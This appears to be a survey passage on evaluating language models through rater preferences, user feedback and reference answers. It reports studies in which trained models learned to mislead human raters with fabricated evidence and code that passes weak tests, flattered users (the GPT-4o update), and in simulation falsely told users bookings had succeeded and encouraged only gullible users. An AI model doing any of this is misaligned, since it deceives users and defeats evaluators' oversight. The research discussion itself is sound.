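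| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF was therefore probably justified, because it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. On Arena, voters rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This may be because Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers only imagined that they had written the requests. But the datasets also differ in their topics and models, so we cannot determine the cause from this comparison. It does show that the preference for misplaced agreement varies between groups of raters, so a new panel may expose it.

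### Errors that take too long to find

Raters miss some errors because they don't have time to find them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), much more than most people can read in that time.

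In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on Arena votes and once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments in the same reading task. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest available tests, because raters in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

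| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | False approval before training | False approval after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that both models got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on harder questions. Raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. The students spent slightly longer on its programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 for the starting model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

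The trained reading models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments, whereas the starting model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained programming model produced tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to write. One of its programs passed every test a rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see.

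Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary preference training caused these results, because they found what they consider major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so its scores could not reflect whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. As a result, it could learn little besides how to produce convincing arguments.

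The critics then reran the version with Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training to about 70%. The original team replied that it had left out the passages deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. This leaves intact Wen and colleagues' finding that experienced people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But how often normal training produces such models is now in doubt. A model that can find the right answer can earn approval by giving it, so the risk is probably greatest on tasks too hard for both the model and its raters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness in a separate run, it gave more correct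 answers, and its wrong ones misled raters far less often.

### Helping raters find the errors

Evaluators can reduce false approval, but most ways of doing so make each judgment more expensive.

Specialists can catch errors that lay readers miss, but less reliably when they have to hurry. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

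Giving raters more time should help when they can find the answer in the material they have. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' time limits, so their study doesn't show by how much extra time would have reduced false approval. They paid up to $3 for three minutes' work, or up to $60 an hour. At that rate, giving raters 15 minutes to read the passage would raise the maximum cost of 500 judgments from $1,500 to $7,500.

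An evaluator can keep this cost down by having raters slowly check only a random sample. The evaluator can then use the slow judgments to correct the quick ones, just as one would use human ratings to correct an LLM judge.

Tools help if they reveal errors that raters would not have thought to look for. The students could run the programs but still missed faults because they had to invent the tests themselves. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem, and giving raters the results of those tests would have exposed most of the faults they missed. For factual answers, an evaluator could supply the relevant sources instead of expecting raters to find them in three minutes.

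Another language model can also write a critique that points out possible errors. Such critiques are inexpensive, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critique can also lead raters to reject a right answer, so the evaluator should measure how critiques change how often raters accept both right and wrong answers.

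Replacing the raters with an LLM judge can introduce the same faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose grading rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained under rules that played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't establish that it usually does.

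A cheaper change is to have raters look for specific errors before they give an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who did this gave scores more closely related to the errors they had marked. The team paid them 60p per pair instead of 30p. But this method only gives more weight to the errors that raters notice. Raters also confused one fault with another, marking off-topic answers as less factual even when they were just as accurate.

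An evaluator can measure how much raters miss by inserting known mistakes into good answers, mixing these answers with the others, and counting how many the raters accept. The mistakes need to be as subtle as the ones that matter. An answer to the wrong question tests only whether raters are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers caught nearly all such answers but missed most factual errors.

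Even subtle planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a trained model makes on its own. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own trained model, it did little better than chance. A false approval rate based on planted errors is therefore best treated as a minimum.

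To compare two models, the evaluator also needs wrong answers that the models themselves produced. Detecting a rise in false approval from 40% to 60% with 90% power takes about 126 wrong answers from each model. If half of each model's answers are wrong, the evaluator has to check about 250 answers per model.

### Adjusting for length

The effect of length can be estimated without hiring anyone. Suppose the new model's answer is the longer one in 800 of 1,000 comparisons and wins 65% of those, but wins only 45% of the 200 in which it is shorter. Its overall win rate is

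0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 61%

If each model had written the longer answer equally often, the new model would have won (65% + 45%)/2 = 55% of the comparisons. A more precise version adds length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(new model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + k × d))

Here d is how much longer the new model's answer is, k measures how strongly raters respond to length, and m is the new model's advantage when both answers are equally long. The evaluator estimates m and k from the votes and reports the win rate at d = 0. The formula can also include the number of headings or bullet points, much as Frick and colleagues adjusted their Arena ratings for style.

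The adjustment takes almost no effort, but it treats padding and substance alike. If the new model's answers are longer because they include a warning that the old model left out, the adjustment removes credit for part of a real improvement. It also doesn't correct for errors that raters failed to notice. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned from Stack Exchange upvotes to write longer answers of lower quality. Adjusting for length would have removed the advantage of the extra words, but would not have shown that the quality had fallen.

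### Style as part of what people want

Some people would object to calling any of these preferences a bias. A clear, well-organised answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, and a warm reply may be right for someone who is upset. On this view, an evaluator who removes the effects of length, tone and agreement is overruling the people the model is meant to serve.

The objection holds for some of the evidence. Much of the preference for agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data was for agreeing with users who were right. Many of the longer answers in Hosking and colleagues' study may well have been better.

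Appealing to raters' taste in style does not work when they were judging facts. Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether an answer contained a factual error, which does not depend on how confident the answer sounds. The students in Wen and colleagues' study lost money when they accepted a faulty program, so they can hardly have accepted it because they liked its style.

An evaluator can find out which explanation applies by showing raters the verified errors in both answers and asking them to choose again. Raters who switch had missed something the first time, while those who still choose the confident answer prefer it despite its errors.

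The evaluator can also sort the comparisons by which answers are right, using an answer key or a slow check. Here is an invented example with 400 comparisons:

| Which answer is right | Comparisons | New model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Only the new model's | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Only the old model's | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Neither | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Total | 400 | 245 (61%) |

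Each model is right 250 times, so the new model's 61% win rate does not reflect better accuracy. When both answers are right, raters prefer the new model 60% of the time, and the developer can accept that as a legitimate preference for its style. But raters choose the wrong answer half the time when only the old model is right, compared with 20% of the time when only the new model is right.

Raters therefore seem to be missing the new model's errors because of its style. With only 50 comparisons, the 50% figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the evaluator should collect more pairs in which only one answer is right before deciding how serious the problem is.

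## Measuring user satisfaction

Users judge answers that they themselves needed. A popular product records their reactions at almost no cost, so developers use this feedback to test and train models.

### How developers collect the signals

No developer can observe satisfaction itself. The usual substitutes are:

| Signal | How the developer collects it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user clicks a button under an answer | Everyone who doesn't click |
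| Rating after a conversation | The product asks for a score for the whole conversation | Which answer was good or bad, and consequences that appear later |
| Side-by-side choice | The product shows two answers to the user's own request and asks for the better one | Whether either answer was good |
| Return visits | The developer counts users who are active again after a set time | Why they came back |
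| Next message | People or a language model read what the user writes next and look for praise or complaints | Users who leave without a word |

An A/B test compares two models on any of these signals by randomly assigning each user to one model, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. The test should assign users rather than individual messages, because people who see both models in one conversation may react to the switch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes running such tests on a small number of users before a launch and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

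Return visits take longer to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether new users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark an answer with a heart, were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-point rise in a user's first-day rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds. For a user with a 30% chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a 31.6% chance. The link is weak, and it may not be causal, since people who already like the product are more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

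Some signals can be collected without asking users for feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots 1,336 questions. Adding these recordings raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Mouse movements could cover people who never click a feedback button, but few users would let a company film their eyes.

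### What users know and what they complain about

A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the total is right, while a rater has to imagine the spreadsheet. Users also know who the answer is for, what they have already tried, and which part of the answer they needed most.

Raters, unlike users, follow the evaluator's instructions and have no personal interest in being told that their behavior was justified.

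Users reveal some of what they know when they complain. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from people trying out models on the Arena website, and WildChat from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was users rephrasing a request, pointing out an error or asking for something missing. Buttons yield far less feedback. For example, Meta's users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages.

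Counting complaints is still a poor way to score a model. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message, it found only 36% of those that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better, but even people struggle to judge how well a conversation went. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on a large study of ChatGPT's users, reports that people rating the quality of 149 conversations agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (κ = 0.13).

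A complaint may also add a new request instead of pointing out a fault. For example, a user might get a good pasta recipe and only then mention being vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations. It classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

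Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that many prompts followed by praise in the Arena conversations were attempts to get a model to break its rules, and that users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

Researchers disagree about how useful the complaints are for improving answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, one using the complaint and one starting from scratch. A reward model given only the original request scored the answer using the complaint higher 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, so these answers still did no better than those written from scratch. Training smaller models on the answers that used complaints usually raised scores on a set of short questions, but not on longer, harder ones.

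Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the automatic judges were at fault. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and showed both revisions to a strong LLM judge that had not seen the complaint. The judge preferred the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

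This supports the idea that users notice things an outside judge misses, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because another LLM decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its verdicts matched a person's only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.24). They were much more reliable on good answers in which the researchers had planted errors (κ = 0.81). Feedback on those answers raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But a language model that knew about the planted error wrote this feedback, so the result shows that accurate complaints help but doesn't show how often real users make them.

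An evaluator learns the most from complaints by reading them. A hundred complaints about a new model can reveal a fault nobody had thought to test for, even if their number is a poor measure of how many users are satisfied.

### Who clicks the buttons

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and the ones who do are not a random sample. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with an answer, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs up, and 6% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 × 0.02 = 18 get a thumbs up and 100 × 0.06 = 6 get a thumbs down. Then 18/24, or 75%, of clicks are positive, well below the true satisfaction rate of 90%.

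An evaluator could live with that error if it stayed the same from one model to the next. But a model can change how willing people are to click. If a warmer tone raises the satisfied users' click rate from 2% to 3%, the positive share becomes 82%, although no additional user is satisfied. A real improvement can produce the same figure:

| | Old model | Warmer tone | Better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
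| Satisfied users | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Satisfied users who click | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Thumbs up per 1,000 answers | 18 | 27 | 18.6 |
| Thumbs down per 1,000 answers | 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Positive share of clicks | 75% | 82% | 82% |

Reporting the two counts separately helps. In this example, better answers reduce the thumbs down by 30%, while the warmer tone leaves them unchanged. However, a warm tone may make dissatisfied users reluctant to complain, which would also reduce the thumbs down.

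The evaluator has two observed numbers and three unknown ones: the share of satisfied users and the rates at which satisfied users click thumbs up and unsatisfied users click thumbs down. With 1.8% of answers getting a thumbs up and 0.6% a thumbs down, anything from 1.8% to 99.4% of users could be satisfied. Collecting a million answers would pin down the share of clicks that are thumbs up, 75%, to within about half a point, but it wouldn't narrow this range. An A/B test doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the two groups of users alike, but the model they talk to can still affect how readily they click.

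Han and colleagues found that Meta's heart reactions clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and what they call "AI bonding", and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A model that has more of these conversations will get more hearts, even if its answers are no better. Users also seldom react positively to a refusal, including when refusing was right.

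The best remedy is to choose users at random and ask them. Suppose the product asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether an answer helped, 40% reply, and 85% of those say yes. Then at least 34% of all 1,000 are satisfied, and at most 94%. That range is wide, but it no longer depends on who chose to click. The evaluator can narrow it by reminding or paying a random sample of the users who did not reply.

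### Training on the signal used for the test

Han and colleagues also trained a model to get more hearts. They built a reward model that predicted whether an answer would get one. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score predicted the change in the real rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. They then used the reward model, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a large Llama 3 model, and compared three versions in a live A/B test. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%.

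Each version answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 hearts, so a 9.7% gain would add about 97. The standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is about 45. The 28% gain is therefore clearly real, but the 9.7% gain is only just significant if the groups were no larger than a million prompts each.

The users were not necessarily better served, since the scores for helpfulness and safety fell and the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. A model trained with too much weight on hearts could end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The A/B test showed that the training had reached its target, but the same signal could not show whether the target was a good one. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score for release decisions only alongside other checks, including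 one for factual accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of user feedback misleading a developer. OpenAI says it trains such updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

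Before launch, offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. But some of the expert testers who try out each new model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the company's release checks did not test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users, and it launched the model.

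The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. If the new version got more thumbs up, that showed only that the training had worked as designed. The side-by-side choices and patterns of use could have been more independent evidence, but flattery probably improves those too. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much rewarding the ratings contributed to the flattery, and the company calls its own explanation an early assessment.

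OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and publish each update's known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

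These were promises made within days of the failure, and outsiders can test whether they worked only on later models. They could ask each new version the same questions about personal conflicts and record how often it sides with the user.

### Preferring the model that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these writers behaved badly, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Across all the study's data, the models affirmed what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The models tested are too old to show whether OpenAI's new rules helped.

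The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect readers. In two experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model. The researchers randomly assigned each person an affirming or a disapproving model.

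| Result of the live chat | Affirming model compared with disapproving model |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher |

The effect on willingness to make amends was larger in the imagined conflicts, at 28% and 21%. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

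The quality ratings are the most worrying result for an evaluator. Judging from its confidence interval, the 9% difference in rated quality corresponds to a win rate of roughly 59% for the affirming model. A developer who chose between the two models by post-conversation ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise. Trust and the intention to return also favoured this model, so adding those measures would have made the developer more confident in that choice.

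The evidence of harm is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where other people had already decided who was in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody knew who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case the disapproving model gave them worse advice. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after one conversation, and all participants lived in the United States. There was no neutral model for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as agreement.

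Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which a model might distort a user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the distortion had actually happened, ratings were well below average if it affected people's value judgments or actions, but above average if it affected their view of reality. One possible reason is that people can come to regret what they did, but don't know when a belief they hold is false. The study could not compare these ratings with how the same users would have rated a different answer.

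Long conversations are also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. In *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue longer when a chatbot endorsed the user's delusions.

### Harm to a few users

Average satisfaction can be high even when a model treats a small group of users badly. Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on user feedback could produce such a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

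In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users reacted badly to news of the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs, and only 2% of the simulated users were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users while still giving everybody else proper advice.

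Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% gullible users. If an evaluator read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a gullible user, and any that did would probably have a thumbs up. Even if every user in a group this small complained, average satisfaction would fall by at most two points.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by having an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of making one ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

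The study involved no real people, so it shows that this kind of targeting is possible but not how common it is. The risk is greater with users than with hired raters. A model normally receives no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal their opinions, moods and troubles in conversation, which gives the model information it could use to target them individually.

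### The case for satisfaction

Users' opinions still matter alongside those of experts, because the model exists to serve its users. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary people's priorities. On matters of taste, such as the tone of a message to a friend, the user's opinion is the best evidence. A user who clicks thumbs down has usually noticed a real problem, as OpenAI still maintained after the failed update.

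It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that any single human baseline is imperfect. They were replying to a letter in *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, which Simanaitis Says (2026) dates to July 2026. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort in the evening and criticism of their CV the next morning.

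This defence works when people know what they are getting. Participants in the experiments often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one, so their high ratings rested partly on a mistake about the model. An evaluator can discount those ratings without overruling what these users wanted.

An evaluator can test for this mistake. After a conversation about a conflict, the product could describe the same events to the model from the other person's side, show the user the model's answer, and ask them to rate the first answer again. Users who see the model agree with both sides may lower their rating. Those who still rate the first answer highly probably wanted the support it gave.

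### Getting better evidence from users

Users who rate advice later have had time to find out whether it was good. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given after a simulation of the advice's consequences. The model trained on immediate ratings scored higher on immediate satisfaction, so an evaluator who collected only those ratings would have chosen it. But the model trained on the later ratings scored higher in hindsight, had a much lower rate of regret and did better on the study's measure of true utility.

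Outside a simulation, the evaluator has to wait for later feedback, and fewer people reply. If only 10% of a random sample answer a week later and 85% of them are satisfied, the share of the whole sample that is satisfied could be anywhere from 8.5% to 98.5%. Following up persistently with a few hundred people is usually better than sending one message to a hundred thousand. Waiting also doesn't correct the ratings of users who never discover that an answer was wrong.

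Where a record exists, evaluators can measure outcomes instead of relying on users' opinions. For a booking assistant, they can compare what it told users with the airline's records, a check that would have exposed every false claim in the simulated bookings. For customer support, they can count how many people contact the company again about the same problem. For a coding assistant, they can check whether its changes pass the project's tests. Personal advice rarely leaves such a clear record, and flattery is hardest to detect there.

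A developer can also keep some signals out of training and use them only for testing. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go into the reward, the developer can test with random surveys, delayed ratings and outcome records. Side-by-side choices would be a poor test, because flattery can sway them as well as thumbs ratings.

A signal can influence a model even if it isn't part of the reward. A developer who tries ten versions in A/B tests and releases the one with the most satisfied users selects for whatever pleases them, and this effect can add up over several updates. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight carries a similar risk, because if delayed ratings become a training target, a rise in them is no longer independent evidence that users are better off.

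## Comparing answers with gold-standard references

Ratings, clicks and return visits depend on how people react to an answer, but a reference answer stays the same whatever people think of the model. Evaluators call a reference answer a gold standard when they trust it enough to treat it as the truth. Comparing a model's answers with it can support the claim that they are in fact better, but only if the trust is justified and the comparison detects the differences that matter.

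### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest reference is an exact key, such as a number, a name or the letter of the right option. A program checks whether the model's final answer matches it. This costs almost nothing, and the result doesn't depend on a rater's taste. But a strict program rejects "20 December" when the key is "December 20", so the evaluator has to specify a format or convert dates, units and spellings to a common form.

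A key also makes it easy to compare the trained model with the starting model, because both can answer the same questions. Suppose they answer 500:

| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 320 | 40 |
| Starting model wrong | 60 | 80 |

The trained model gets 380 questions right (76%) and the starting model 360 (72%). Only the 100 questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models were equally good, those questions would split about evenly, with a standard error of 5 questions. They split 60 to 40 in favor of the trained model, which is two standard errors from even, so the 4-point gain is only just significant.

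Longer answers rarely match a key word for word. ROUGE, a family of scores for machine-written summaries, counts how many words an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. A common version is

ROUGE = 2 × shared items / (items in the answer + items in the reference)

Suppose a patient asks when to take a tablet, and the reference is "Take the tablet in the morning before food."

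| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Swallow the pill when you wake, then eat breakfast." | 2 × 1 / (9 + 8) = 12% | 0% |
| "Take the tablet in the morning after food." | 2 × 7 / (8 + 8) = 88% | 2 × 5 / (7 + 7) = 71% |

The good paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference. The wrong answer gets a high score, although it contradicts the reference on whether to eat first. Examples like this help explain why ROUGE has a poor reputation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies that found ROUGE predicts human judgments poorly. In the paper's tests, people preferred summaries from a model trained with a reward model to summaries chosen for a high ROUGE score.

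Embeddings deal better with paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The evaluator compares the lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. An embedding can place "pill" close to "tablet", but it probably also places "before food" close to "after food", because both concern the same subject. The method may therefore miss a timing mistake that matters to the patient.

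Finally, a person or an LLM judge can read the answer beside the reference and decide whether the two agree in substance. Graders need rules for doubtful cases. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told human graders to reject "December" when the reference was "December 20", but to accept extra information that was not wrong. Graders who did not know enough to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" for a second look.

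An LLM judge given the reference answer grades answers to short factual questions almost as well as a person does. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge's labels matched a human annotator's on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several.

The evaluator can also run an ordinary blind preference comparison between the model's answer and the reference. Judges can then prefer the model's answer to the reference, but the result has the same weaknesses as other preference comparisons.

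### How closely the methods match people

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried several of these methods on the same answers in *HREF*. The models they used are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between tasks are still useful.

The researchers took 438 instructions from 11 kinds of task, each with a human-written answer. For each instruction, they paired answers from four models with one from a fixed baseline model, which made 1,752 comparisons. Two of the four answers were longer than the baseline's and two were shorter, so length did not consistently favor the baseline or the other models. Four raters judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer.

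To score a method, Lyu and colleagues checked how often it matched the majority of three raters, averaging over the four ways of leaving one rater out. They then measured how often the rater left out matched the other three. Here are the results overall and for four kinds of task:

| Method | All tasks | Questions about a supplied text | Numerical data | Open questions | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
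| ROUGE | 60.3% | 70.3% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| Embeddings | 62.5% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B judge, no reference | 66.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 65.3% |
| Same judge with the human-written answer | 67.9% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
| Another rater | 67.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% | 59.5% | 62.6% |

Choosing at random matched the raters 48.2% of the time. The human-written answer helped the judge most on questions about a supplied text and on numerical data, where there is usually one right answer. It also helped with extracting information from a text (75.6%, up from 69.7%). Agreement fell on brainstorming and open questions. A list of things to check when buying a car can be good without resembling anyone else's list, so a single example may mislead the judge.

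Fact checking was an exception to this pattern, since agreement fell by 5 points even though facts have right answers. Each kind of task had about 160 comparisons on average, which gives each percentage a standard error of roughly 4 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On open questions, choosing the shorter answer matched the raters 61.6% of the time, more often than any other method.

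A single rater's individual tastes and careless slips lower their agreement with the majority. A judge with average taste and few slips can match the majority more often, even if it shares all of the majority's mistakes, so the judge's 67.9% does not mean that it was a better judge than a person.

Lyu and colleagues also combined the methods, using whichever had agreed best with people on each kind of task. This raised agreement to 69.4%, but they chose the methods and measured the improvement on the same votes, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

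### What a reference adds to a capable judge

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. The researchers tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets of human-labelled comparisons, one of them from HREF. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote references for most of the datasets. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference, the judges picked the answer people preferred 73.7% of the time, and adding references raised this to 79.1%.

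The wording of the prompt mattered. Adding references to two older prompts that gave little guidance on how to use them raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Shi and colleagues instead told the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it. References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

Weak judges gained most:

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
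|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |

A judge that can already produce a good answer benefits less from another model's attempt, so machine-written references may add little on ordinary questions for the much stronger judges of late 2026. A reference can still help if it contains information the judge lacks. When Shi and colleagues gave human-edited references to frontier models of the time, every model improved on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons.

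A judge that scores one answer at a time has no other answer or reference to compare it with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models each score the same answers ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time. Some also gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 to answers that had lost an earlier comparison, which left little room to score better answers higher. They did not test whether references would have fixed these problems.

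### When several answers are good

An answer can be right and still differ from the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) measured how often this misleads a judge, using legal questions with official answers. GPT-4o answered the questions, and people and an LLM judge then marked its answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
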